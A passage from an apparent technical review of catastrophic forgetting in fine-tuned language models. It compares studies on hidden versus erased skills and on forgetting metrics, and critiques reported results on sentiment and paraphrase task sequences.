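The evidence for the shared shift is good, at least in these small models. At the bottom of the collapse, subtracting the average change in answer scores across group A's facts of each kind raised recall from 53% to 99%. Even without this correction, the right answer still scored highest among the answers in its own list for 97% of group A's facts. In a simpler transformer without feed-forward layers, ordinary recall fell to 12%, but the right answer still ranked first in its own list for 86% of the facts.

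It is less clear whether the same mechanism explains Zheng and colleagues' earlier experiment, which drew the new people's universities and cities from the same pools as the old people's. Palit and colleagues found only a slow decline under that condition. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, and Palit and colleagues suggest only that their shift may be one form of lost alignment.

### The same test in a pretrained model

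Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights, on new facts. These were either about invented people with random employers, cities and languages, or about which manufacturers make certain little-known real products. During fine-tuning, they tracked 422 other real-world facts, 87% of which the model recalled at the start.

To undo the shared shift, the researchers found the single direction in which each weight matrix had changed most and removed that part of the change. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

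| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, direction removed | New facts recalled | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Recall of the old facts began to recover as the model learned new facts about invented people, but when the new facts were about real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned all of them. The researchers think this is because a product hints at its maker, since a car probably comes from a carmaker, so the shared direction stays useful and training never removes it. However, they tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways.

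Removing the direction seems to have done more than undo some of the training, although it also made the model worse on the new facts. The edited model recalled 66% of the new product facts and 79% of the old facts. When the unedited model reached 66% on the new facts during training, it recalled 72% of the old ones.

These results all concern recall of facts, so they may not transfer directly to sentiment and paraphrase tasks. Still, a paraphrase stage seems to meet similar conditions for a collapse, since every prompt follows the same template and every answer is one of two labels. Paraphrase examples also share many features that help predict the label, which makes them more like the real products than the invented people. If the account applies, paraphrase training could block access to a sentiment skill and never restore it by itself.

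The timing of the measurement also matters, because a tester who measures only at the end of a short stage can't know whether the score is near the bottom of a dip. In the small transformers, the low point came between step 20 and step 100, depending on the learning rate, batch size and architecture. Lu's six-task sequence has 200 steps per task, but his models are much larger and he trains them with LoRA, so the step counts aren't comparable.

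### Fast suppression and slow drift

A month later, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) also separated a quick loss of behavior from a slow loss of what underlies it, in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They trained transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways (six in the main experiment), then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six.

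The models soon stopped producing the three missing expansions but could still process them. When these expansions appeared in the context, the models still predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible, and replacing a common expansion with a missing one barely changed their hidden states. This ability broke down only after orders of magnitude more training.

The learning rate η also affects the two kinds of loss differently. If successive training steps push a weight in the same direction, it moves about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel and it moves about η√t. The time needed to move a given distance is then proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates spanning a factor of ten and found that the time to suppress the behavior followed 1/η, while the time to lose the representations followed 1/η².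 A learning rate ten times lower therefore delays suppression of the behavior about tenfold and loss of the representations about a hundredfold.

This suggests that a short, gentle fine-tuning stage mostly hides old skills, while a long or aggressive one destroys them. The erosion Palit and colleagues describe is also slow, but they attribute it to what the model learns about particular new facts, whereas Luo and colleagues attribute it to accumulated noise in the weight updates. Unlike the collapse, the suppression doesn't reverse while fine-tuning continues.

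The main experiment narrows the model's training data instead of teaching it a new task, which limits the comparison with a paraphrase stage. In a second experiment, which is closer to ordinary language, the researchers trained a small model on documents that switched at random between English and French, then on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French. Its hidden states began to lose the distinction between real and scrambled French sentences only after that. In tests on two code-writing models, the researchers found the same gap between output and hidden states only in limited cases.

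### Function vectors

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the point at which a fine-tuned model picks the wrong task. Their tool is the function vector, a list of numbers that represents a task inside the model. They computed it as follows:

1. They gave the model prompts with several correctly solved examples of the task and recorded the average output of each attention head, a component that carries information from one part of the text to another.
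2. They scrambled the labels in the examples, so that the model usually failed, and put back the recorded average for one head at a time.
3. They took the ten heads that most raised the probability of the right answer and added up their averages.

In this view, the model answers correctly only if the input activates the right function vector and the model can carry out the task once that vector is active. Jiang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly damages the input's ability to activate the vector.

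Researchers fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights on sequences of tasks with written instructions, and kept testing their general abilities. One test was HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Adding the original HellaSwag vector to a fine-tuned model's hidden states raised its score by 7.3 points on average in one experiment. Subtracting the vector of the task the model had just learned, instead of adding the HellaSwag vector, raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1 in one case.

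The subtraction experiment is more convincing than the addition experiment. Subtracting the new vector gives the model no information about HellaSwag, so the extra correct answers must come from an ability it still had. Adding the old vector does give the model information about the old task, if only about which task it is. The team also tried adding it at five layers and reported the best result, which probably makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would with a layer fixed in advance.

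In the same work, adding solved examples to the prompt made forgetting look worse, although one would expect them to help a model find the right task. After Llama-2-7B-chat was fine-tuned on a sequence of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples, and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five examples in the prompt. A tester who used those examples to check whether the ability could be recovered would have concluded that it was mostly gone. Recovery with a changed prompt is good evidence that a skill survives, but a failure to recover it may only mean that the prompt was the wrong one.

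### Why a recovery test on SST-2 needs a control

Zheng and colleagues' definition of spurious forgetting rules out relearning by requiring that the retraining data share no knowledge with the test. Their biographies meet this condition, but SST-2 can't. A retraining sentence that calls a film tedious teaches the model something about every other review that uses the word. A recent language model has also learned the meaning of "tedious" before fine-tuning, so it may need only a few labeled sentences to become good at SST-2, whether or not it has trained on the task before.

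A quick recovery on SST-2 doesn't by itself show that the model kept the skill. In an invented example, a model trained on SST-2, MRPC and QQP has fallen to 60% on SST-2, and retraining on 32 labeled sentences lifts it to 92%. The tester should then retrain the base model on the same 32 sentences, with the same settings and number of steps. If the base model reaches only 80%, the earlier training left the model with something that speeds up relearning. If it also reaches 92%, the recovery is no evidence that anything from the SST-2 stage survived.

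However, a tie wouldn't show that the model had lost the sentiment skill. Both models may be using what they learned about praise and complaint in pretraining. The control isolates what the SST-2 stage added to the base model, which may be very little if the base model was already good at sentiment. The two models may also get different reviews right even when their totals are equal.

A second control would help if the base model does worse in the comparison. MRPC and QQP train a model to answer a short prompt with a one-word label, and that alone might speed up relearning of SST-2. The tester could train another copy of the base model on only MRPC and QQP, then train it on the same 32 sentences. Any advantage that the model trained on all three tasks has over this copy would have to come from the SST-2 stage.

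Luo and colleagues' bilingual experiment shows how much the choice of control matters. After the English-only stage, they trained the model on mixed text again and measured how quickly it regained its French. They compared it with a model that had only ever seen English and with a randomly initialized one. A model that had spent 100 steps on English alone regained its French almost at once. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as the model that had never seen French. But that model learned French faster than the random one, because knowing one language helps with learning another. With only the random model for comparison, the researchers might have mistaken that help for remembered French.

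A model can also recover a skill slowly, and so fail a recovery test, while still having much of that skill. In the artificial language, relearning the suppressed forms took longer and longer as fine-tuning went on, and this slowdown began while a probe could still read the relevant symbols almost perfectly from the hidden states. Relearning was slow because the models first had to undo a strong tendency to avoid those forms. At the lowest level of the grammar, it took longer than learning from scratch.

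Small differences on SST-2 also need to be interpreted carefully, because the result depends on which 32 sentences the tester picks for retraining, as well as on chance error from the test set. It makes sense to repeat the whole comparison with several sets of 32 sentences.

### A hidden skill is still lost to the user

These results can still be called forgetting if forgetting is measured by accuracy, because a skill that the model doesn't apply is no help to its user. At the end of the second task, Zheng and colleagues' model answered about one in nine of the old questions correctly, and it would have performed that way for anyone who used it. Its forgetting score would correctly measure lost performance but shouldn't be read as a measure of erased knowledge.

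This reply seems right to me about the word "forgetting", but the difference still matters to anyone repairing the model.

A model may recover hidden knowledge after a few examples, while erased knowledge has to be taught again from the full dataset. Repair takes labeled examples of the old task and another round of training, and it can damage the newer skill. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from OLMo after 400 steps of training on facts about invented people, recall of the old facts rose from 38% to 70%, but recall of the new ones fell from 90% to 40%. A report of a recovered SST-2 score should therefore include the paraphrase scores from the same retrained model, because retraining may have restored the sentiment skill while damaging the paraphrase skill.

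## Forgetting as lost answers and lost general abilities

Some researchers think average accuracy on a few fine-tuned tasks is the wrong measure of forgetting, whether or not the weights still encode the old skill. Newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones in the average. The average also covers only the tasks in the sequence, though people usually choose a pretrained model for the many other things it can do.

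### Gains can hide losses

Suppose a model gets 94% of SST-2's 872 validation sentences right before a paraphrase stage and 90% afterward. This four-point drop could mean that the model lost 35 correct answers and gained none, or that it lost 78 and gained 43.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count the two kinds of change separately. They test a model on the same questions before and after training. Forgetting, F, is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and the gain, G, is the share that go from wrong to right. (They call G backward transfer, a name that elsewhere means the net change.) The two are linked to accuracy by

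change in accuracy = G − F

Accuracy alone limits the possible values of F. In the SST-2 example, the model had only 6% of the sentences wrong at the start, so it can't have gained more than 6% or lost more than 10%. The range is much wider when accuracy is middling. In the *GeRe* matrix, Yelp accuracy fell 2.9 points, from 64.7% just after training to 61.8% after the SST-2 stage, so the model could have lost anywhere from 2.9% to 38.2% of its answers.

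Harmon and colleagues argue that this matters most for knowledge, since remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They contrast knowledge with tests whose items are interchangeable, such as pictures of cats. SST-2 seems closer to the cat pictures, because nobody needs the model to get one particular validation sentence right. Average accuracy is therefore a fair summary of the skill.

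The separate counts of losses and gains are still useful there. If most of the 78 lost sentences were negative reviews, a shop that uses the model to find complaints would want to know. The counts also help estimate how much of the fall could be due to chance. The typical error in that four-point difference is about 0.7 points with 35 losses and no gains, but about 1.3 points with 78 losses and 43 gains.

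### Correcting for lucky guesses

Counting answers that change from right to wrong overstates forgetting when a model guesses. Suppose a model chooses between two labels at random both before and after training. It is right half the time in each case, so it is right before training and wrong afterward on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the items. The count would show 25% forgetting even though the model had learned nothing it could lose.

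Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these accidental changes. They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among the k options. Wrong guesses then outnumber lucky ones by k − 1 to 1, so at accuracy a

share of lucky answers = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

A model with 94% accuracy on a two-label task has 6% of its answers wrong. The formula puts another 6% down to luck and credits the remaining 88% to knowledge. To estimate how many answers went from right to wrong by chance, they multiply the lucky share before training by the error rate afterward:

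F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Corrected forgetting is F − F_chance, or zero if the difference is negative. For the two random classifiers, it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, as it should be.

They also report the most a model could have forgotten, which is the share of answers credited to knowledge before training:

F_max = (k × a_before − 1) / (k − 1)

On a four-option test, a model that starts at 80% accuracy could forget up to 73% of the questions. A model that starts at 27% could forget less than 3%, so a small loss in its case would not be evidence of good retention.

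In the paper's example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%. The paper gives raw forgetting as 10% and corrected forgetting as "only about 6%", but the formula gives 8%, because the chance part is 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 0.02. Raw forgetting is 10% only if no wrong answers became right. If some did, more right answers must have become wrong to produce the same fall, and corrected forgetting would be above 8%, so no pattern of answers with these accuracies gives 6%.

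That slip affects only an illustration, but the correction has a more serious weakness. It applies the overall error rate after training to the questions the model had guessed right. This assumes those questions are no harder than the others, but the model will probably have to guess at them again.

A model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest would score 70%. If it were tested again without further training, it would guess right the first time and wrong the second on 40% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 7.5% of the questions. The formula's estimate of these cases is only 10% × 30% = 3%, so it would give 4.5% forgetting for a model that hasn't changed.

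A similar bias could appear in the real experiments, because the models' outputs are partly random. It may well be smaller than 4.5%, since a model that gets a question wrong often repeats the same mistake. Harmon and colleagues advise averaging over several runs, which reduces noise but not this kind of bias. A simple check would be to test the base model twice and count how many answers change without any fine-tuning.

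### Why the correction fails on MRPC

The assumption of even guessing fits paraphrase detection poorly. A model that can't do the task may well give every pair the same label. If that label is "equivalent", the model scores 68% on MRPC, and the formula gives 36% as the share of pairs it knows.

The correction does even worse if the model's favored label changes. Suppose the model answers "equivalent" to every pair before a later stage and "not equivalent" to every pair afterward. The table shows the result on MRPC and on an invented test with equal numbers of each label.

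| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right to wrong | Chance part | Corrected forgetting | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 68% | 32% | 68% | 22% | 46% | 36% |
| Balanced labels | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

The model never learned anything about paraphrase, yet the corrected score shows heavy forgetting on both test sets. The score also exceeds what Harmon and colleagues present as the maximum for corrected forgetting. Balancing the labels doesn't solve the problem.

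A milder version of this could easily occur in a GLUE sequence. The most common label is "equivalent" in MRPC but "not duplicate" in QQP, so a model that trains on QQP after MRPC may become more likely to label two sentences as different. Testers can detect this by counting losses and gains separately for each true label. If nearly all the losses are on equivalent pairs and nearly all the gains are on non-equivalent pairs, the model's bias toward one label has probably changed more than its ability to compare sentences.

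### Abilities outside the sequence

A model might finish the sequence with high scores on sentiment and paraphrase but be much worse at arithmetic than when it started. The accuracy matrix has no column for arithmetic, so the model's forgetting score would still be close to zero.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, tested whether models lose general abilities when fine-tuned on a sequence of tasks. They trained models with one to seven billion weights on five writing tasks in a fixed order, from simplifying text to composing headlines. After each stage, they measured general knowledge (using MMLU), reasoning and reading comprehension, none of which were trained in the sequence.

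Their forgetting score is the percentage drop from the base model's score, averaged over all five stages. An early loss therefore counts for more than a late one, and the forgetting score can differ from the loss at the end. For example, the reading comprehension score of BLOOMZ-7.1B, the largest model they trained in its family, fell from 48.8% to 33.1%. This is a relative loss of 32%, but the forgetting score was 26.8%.

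Among the BLOOMZ models, the larger ones generally forgot more. However, the smallest started at only 27.2% on MMLU and the largest at 33.1%. By Harmon and colleagues' formula, the smallest could have forgotten at most about 3% of the questions and the largest about 11%. Both finished near 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Luo, Yang and colleagues suggest that the larger models lost more because they started with higher scores.

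According to the same study, general instruction training protects a model from later forgetting. LLaMA-7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU, while Alpaca-7B, its instruction-trained version, fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%. But the other pair of models, BLOOM and its instruction-trained version BLOOMZ, showed the opposite. At 7.1 billion weights, BLOOMZ had a higher forgetting score than BLOOM in all three areas. It still finished slightly ahead in all three because it had started further ahead.

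### Losses that TRACE's average conceals

In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that the older task sequences were too easy for recent models. Many of the datasets in those sequences had also appeared in instruction-training collections, so a model might have learned a task before the experiment began. They built a new sequence of eight tasks with 5,000 training examples each, including science questions, summaries of council meetings, German text simplification, Python code completion and arithmetic.

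They also measured the average change in score from the base model on six general tests outside the sequence. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of training. Replay means mixing older examples into the new training.

| Test | Base model | All weights trained | LoRA | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.6 | 46.4 | 42.3 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 26.1 | 3.5 | 14.7 | 3.0 |
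| BBH (reasoning) | 40.2 | 30.1 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| TyDiQA (questions in several languages) | 23.5 | 33.2 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 70.6 | 77.9 | 53.4 | 75.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.2 | 76.5 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
| Average change on these six | – | −2.6 | −7.0 | −2.3 |
| Backward transfer on the eight trained tasks | – | −8.3 | −45.7 | +2.6 |

When all weights are trained, the model loses nearly all its ability to solve GSM8K problems. Its average score falls by only 2.6 points because gains of 9.8 points on TyDiQA and 7.3 on BoolQ offset much of the loss. LoRA has a larger average loss but leaves the model with a math score about four times as high.

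The replay column is the best evidence here that retention within a sequence can be a poor guide to retention outside it. Measured by backward transfer, the model improved slightly on the eight tasks, but its math score fell from 26.1% to 3.0%.

The 13-billion-parameter version lost its math ability just as completely, although the paper gives two different starting accuracies. Accuracy falls from 28.8% to 2% in the abstract and from 43.1% to 2.1% in the results table.

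Part of the math loss may come from the model losing the habit of writing out its steps. The arithmetic tasks in the sequence had only bare numbers as answers, and GSM8K problems are much easier to solve in written steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that reasoning scores rose after the science task, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks. The model may still have been able to solve some of the problems if led to write out the steps, which would make this partly a case of lost access.

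### Testing the sequence and general knowledge together

More recent studies often report both kinds of loss. Wang, Li and colleagues, whose 15-task matrix appeared earlier, trained six models on those tasks in three orders and also tested them on nine MMLU subjects. The figures below are for ordinary LoRA, averaged over the orders and over three groups of subjects.

| Model | Forgetting on the 15 tasks | Forgetting on MMLU |
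|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama3-3B | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 17.9 | 12.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 20.8 | 9.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | 22.8 | 11.3 |

The two columns tend to rise together, but one does not reliably predict the other. Llama3-8B forgot more of the task sequence than Gemma2-9B but lost less on MMLU. Llama3-3B lost the least on MMLU, though two other models forgot less of the sequence.

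The sizes in the two columns aren't directly comparable. The sequence scores are ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, while the MMLU scores are accuracies, and the two columns use different reference scores. The larger value of 8.7, compared with 5.2, therefore doesn't show that Qwen3-8B forgot the tasks more than its general knowledge.

MMLU also tests only a narrow part of what a model could do before fine-tuning. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qwen model with 80 billion weights that was trained on legal text. Afterward it scored 0.4% higher on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% higher on a test of following instructions, but its performance in other languages had dropped by 16.4%.

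### What counts as an ability

Thede and colleagues define forgetting as any systematic drift from the starting model that harms its abilities, default behavior or reliability in following instructions. They sort the abilities into three groups and test them with 28 existing benchmarks, totaling about 19,300 examples. The last column of the table gives one of the larger changes they found after instruction fine-tuning on a mixture that was half legal text. Each figure is relative to the starting score and averaged over one family of models.

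| Group | What it covers | A large change |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | what the model can do with an ideal prompt, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in other languages | other languages: −29.4% (Llama) |
| WILL | what it does by default, such as answering or refusing, and how much it writes | answering underspecified requests: −54.9% (Gemma) |
| HOW | how reliably it follows instructions, uses tools, cites sources and keeps track of a conversation | keeping track of a conversation: −16.6% (Llama) |

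The CAN group is harder to measure than its definition implies. A benchmark uses a particular prompt, which may no longer be the best one after fine-tuning, so a model could score lower because the prompt fails to elicit an ability it still has.

Instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, caused an average loss of 12.7%. Direct preference optimization, which trains it to favor the better of two answers, caused a loss of less than 3%, even in a control experiment with matched training conditions. Fine-tuning on SST-2 and MRPC also trains the model to reproduce given answers, so it is the type of training that caused the larger loss.

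These changes are probably not all forgetting. Gemma models wrote answers that were 39% less wordy after instruction fine-tuning, and *CapTrack* labels any loss above 20% "catastrophic". But a model trained to answer "positive" or "equivalent" will write less, which is the purpose of training a classifier. Refusing to act on an incomplete request may also be sensible. Thede and colleagues accept that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application, but the severity labels don't reflect this.

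Using many metrics also makes it easier to find a loss somewhere. *CapTrack* has 52, and some would fall slightly by chance even in a model that hadn't changed. *CapTrack* averages three runs of each test, which reduces this noise, and the largest drops are far too big to be due to chance. Falls of one or two percent on a single metric deserve less attention.

### Forgetting in real training pipelines

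Companies that release language models also train them in stages, often with much more data than experiments on task sequences use. A developer might train a base model first on code or mathematics, then to follow instructions, and then to reason at length. If sequential training always caused severe forgetting, these models should have lost much of their original knowledge.

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after such training, on 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subject areas. They found low to moderate forgetting in most of the widely used pipelines, and often large gains in mathematics and logic. They contrast this with the severe losses that many continual learning studies report, including those of Haque and of Luo, Yang and colleagues. (The name "continual learning" now also covers tests of agents whose weights never change and which carry experience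 forward in an external memory, as Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, do.)

In the study, forgetting is "low" if it affects under 10% of the questions and "moderate" if it affects 10% to 20%. These are gross losses, with no gains subtracted, so they can't be compared with a forgetting score from an accuracy matrix. A pipeline with "low" forgetting may have lost one answer in twelve while its average accuracy went up.

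There were also clear exceptions:

- Training a base model to reason caused high forgetting in questions about culture and moderate forgetting in general knowledge, though little elsewhere.
- Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct did worse in many subject areas, mostly because it no longer followed the prompt well. It sometimes produced random text in several languages.
- OpenCodeReasoner models, which had narrow training on code, showed consistently high forgetting. When a question had numbers as its options, they gave the number instead of the option's letter.

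In the last two cases, much of the apparent loss comes from the form of the answer. The researchers used another language model to judge answers where simple matching would have failed, and they warn that a wrong answer may only mean that the test didn't bring out information the model had retained. The prompts also differed. Base models saw a few solved examples, while instruction-trained models saw none and had to reason step by step, so comparing a base model with its instruction-trained version mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the prompt.

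Phan, Yang and colleagues report in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that open reasoning models lost core abilities such as perception after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They warn that long training of this kind can make a model forget basic skills unless the training method keeps its behavior close to what it was before.

An average score can support a claim of almost no forgetting even when some abilities decline. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-397B further for legal, tax and news work, and say their approach almost completely eliminates the forgetting that narrow training usually causes. Their average over 24 benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, and 20 of the 24 scores improved. But coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9, factuality from 76.2 to 73.7 and robustness from 66.7 to 60.3.

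More than half of the rise in the average came from two benchmarks, political neutrality (up 45.8 points) and long-context performance (up 22.3). These improvements may be valuable, but they don't make up for the four lost points for someone who wants to use the model for coding. Overall, the results support a claim of limited forgetting better than a claim of almost none.

### What a controlled sequence is still good for

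Someone who accepts these criticisms can still defend training on SST-2 and MRPC in sequence, because the experimenter can change only the second task, or only the number of training steps, and repeat the run. A real pipeline changes many things at once, including the data, the training method, the length of the answers and the prompt. If the finished model is worse at history questions, it is very hard to tell which change was responsible.

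The pipeline studies show how hard it is to identify what causes forgetting. Harmon and colleagues examined models that had large amounts of reasoning training after instruction training. They considered the starting model, the amount of data and model size, but found no single factor that explained which models forgot, and called for better-controlled work. Thede and colleagues had to run extra experiments to find out whether the legal text caused the losses they saw. When they replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general training data, some abilities held up better and others worse.

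Forgetting can be low in development pipelines and high in sequence experiments because the training conditions differ. Developers can mix general data into each stage and reject a version that fails their tests. A sequence experiment normally trains on one task at a time with no old examples, to see what happens under those conditions. The severe losses show what can go wrong without precautions and shouldn't be read as a forecast for a typical released model.

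However, this defense applies only to questions about cause, and it doesn't justify leaving general abilities out of the test. An experimenter who trains on SST-2 and then MRPC could test the base model, and the model after each training stage, on a few hundred knowledge and math questions and save every answer. This would add columns to the accuracy matrix without changing the training, and the experimenter could use the saved answers to count losses and gains as well as compute averages.

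## Two studies that train on sentiment first and paraphrase second

Haque and Lu both train on MRPC immediately after SST-2, but they report mainly averages over tasks. Neither includes a table of SST-2 accuracy before and after the MRPC stage, so readers have to infer the change from the averages.

### Haque's twelve models

Haque's twelve models have between 0.5 and 14 billion weights. The paper lists the four tasks in the order below, which is presumably the order of training. Each example comes with a written instruction, shortened here:

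| Task | Instruction | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | decide if the sentence is positive or negative and return that label | "positive" or "negative" |
| MRPC | determine if the two sentences are paraphrases | "paraphrase" or "not paraphrase" |
| CoLA | determine if the sentence is grammatically correct or incorrect | "correct" or "incorrect" |
| MNLI | determine if the hypothesis is entailed by, neutral to, or contradicts the premise | "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction" |

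The MRPC instruction doesn't tell the model which words to answer with. If the test relies on free generation, a base model that compares the sentences correctly but answers "yes" may get no credit. Some of its apparent improvement at paraphrase after training would then come only from learning the expected wording.

Haque measures learning and forgetting against each task's best accuracy at any point. The first four columns of figures below are Haque's. The last is the final average calculated from the other three, assuming that learning and forgetting are sums over the four tasks.

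| Model | Base model | Learning | Forgetting | Final, reported | Final, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Phi-2 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Orca-2-7B | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.185 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.225 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
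| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.935 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Qwen2.5-7B's learning value of 1.12 is too large to be an average of accuracy gains, but it could plausibly be the total over four tasks. That would mean an average gain of 0.28 per task, from a base accuracy of 0.56 to a best accuracy of 0.84.

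The definitions allow a further check. The best accuracy cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

learning − forgetting = (best − base) − (best − final) = final − base

So the final score equals the base score plus learning minus forgetting. If the columns held averages, Phi-3.5-mini would finish at 0.69 + 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.97, and Qwen2.5-7B at an impossible 1.17. If they hold sums, the final score is the average base score plus a quarter of the difference between learning and forgetting. That gives Phi-3.5-mini 0.69 + 0.28/4 = 0.76, which matches the reported score.

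On this reading, the implied final score is within 0.025 of the reported one for nine of the twelve models. Rounding explains only about half of a 0.025 gap, and ten of the twelve reported scores are higher than the implied ones. The "final" column may therefore average something other than the scores after the last stage, such as scores from several stages.

Qwen2.5-14B's implied final score is 0.64, far from the reported 0.80. A different divisor can't fix this, because a model that forgot more than it learned must end below its starting point, and the table shows this one ending nine points above. If the two values are in the wrong columns, the implied score becomes 0.78, which is close. But Haque also gives 0.935 as this model's forgetting in the text, so any swap happened before the text was written.

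### What the ranking can support

Haque concludes that smaller models such as Phi-3.5-mini keep forgetting to a minimum. Phi-3.5-mini does stand out, because it lost 0.02 in total, or half a point per task, and finished seven points above its starting average.

The table gives much less support to the claim about size. The two smallest models, with 0.5 and 1 billion weights, forgot as much as Llama-2-7B and more than Orca-2-7B. The three models that forgot least are all from Microsoft, so how a model was first trained may matter more than its size. Forgetting does rise with size within the Qwen2.5 family, but the value for the largest model is the one in doubt.

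The ranking also changes when forgetting is measured as a share of what each model gained. Phi-2 has the second-lowest forgetting, but it learned so little that its losses equal two-thirds of its gains. Qwen2.5-7B's forgetting is five times as high, but its losses equal 46% of its gains, and its average rose by 21 points, compared with two for Phi-2. These results are a good reason to prefer Qwen2.5-7B for these four tasks.

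Small differences in the table mean very little. Llama-3.2-3B at 0.225 and Llama-3.2-1B at 0.24 could easily rank in the opposite order in a second run. The paper doesn't give the number of training examples, the learning rate, the number of runs or the method for marking written answers right or wrong. It also doesn't state whether Haque trained all the weights or only an adapter.

According to the text, Orca-2-7B forgot least on SST-2 alone, but according to the caption of a bar chart for the same task, Phi-3.5-mini did. The chart may show totals under the wrong label. Either way, the paper doesn't establish how much the paraphrase stage reduced sentiment accuracy.

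### Lu's six-task sequence

Lu describes the procedure in much more detail, including the 200 training steps per task and the limit of 1,000 test examples. The test uses label scoring, so the model always picks a permitted label. In the main comparison, Lu ran each method with three seeds, which fix a run's random choices.

The study compares several variants of LoRA with Lu's own method, ReCoLoRA. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B in percent, with the standard deviation over the three seeds. The last column is the sum of the two scores, which equals the average of each task's best score.

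| Method | How it differs from LoRA | Final average | Forgetting score | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | – | 86.3 ± 0.7 | 4.1 ± 0.8 | 90.5 |
| PiSSA | starts from the main components of the original weights | 86.2 ± 1.6 | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 90.4 |
| DoRA | learns the size and direction of the weights separately | 85.5 ± 0.6 | 4.9 ± 0.6 | 90.4 |
| AdaLoRA | moves capacity between layers during training | 86.0 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.1 | 87.3 |
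| O-LoRA | adds an adapter per task and discourages overlap between them | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 2.6 ± 0.6 | 89.8 |
| ReCoLoRA, static version | trains the main components first, then the rest | 88.2 ± 0.6 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 90.6 |
| ReCoLoRA-TaskBank | keeps a separate adapter per task and receives the task identity | 89.6 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 89.6 |

LoRA, PiSSA, DoRA and static ReCoLoRA all reach an average best score between 90.4 and 90.6. They learned the tasks about equally well, so their final averages differ almost entirely because of how much they retained. The forgetting scores of these four can therefore be compared fairly, and static ReCoLoRA's advantage of nearly two points over LoRA looks real. Its advantage over O-LoRA in forgetting is only 0.2 of a point, well within the variation between seeds.

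TaskBank can't forget, because later training doesn't change an earlier task's adapter. Lu treats it as an upper bound, but its average is about a point below the average of LoRA's best scores on each task. Part of that gap is probably an artifact, since for most tasks LoRA's best score is the highest of several noisy tests. Training on one task may also help with a later one, as MRPC might with QQP, and this benefit is lost when each task has a separate adapter.

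These averages don't show how much of the forgetting was on SST-2. A forgetting score of 4.1 over six tasks is a total loss of about 25 points. LoRA would get the same score whether it lost five points on each of the first five tasks or nearly all 25 on SST-2.

### Low forgetting caused by poor learning

AdaLoRA has the lowest forgetting score of the methods that train one adapter throughout, less than a third of LoRA's. But its final average is no better than LoRA's. It had less performance to lose because its average best score is three points lower than LoRA's.

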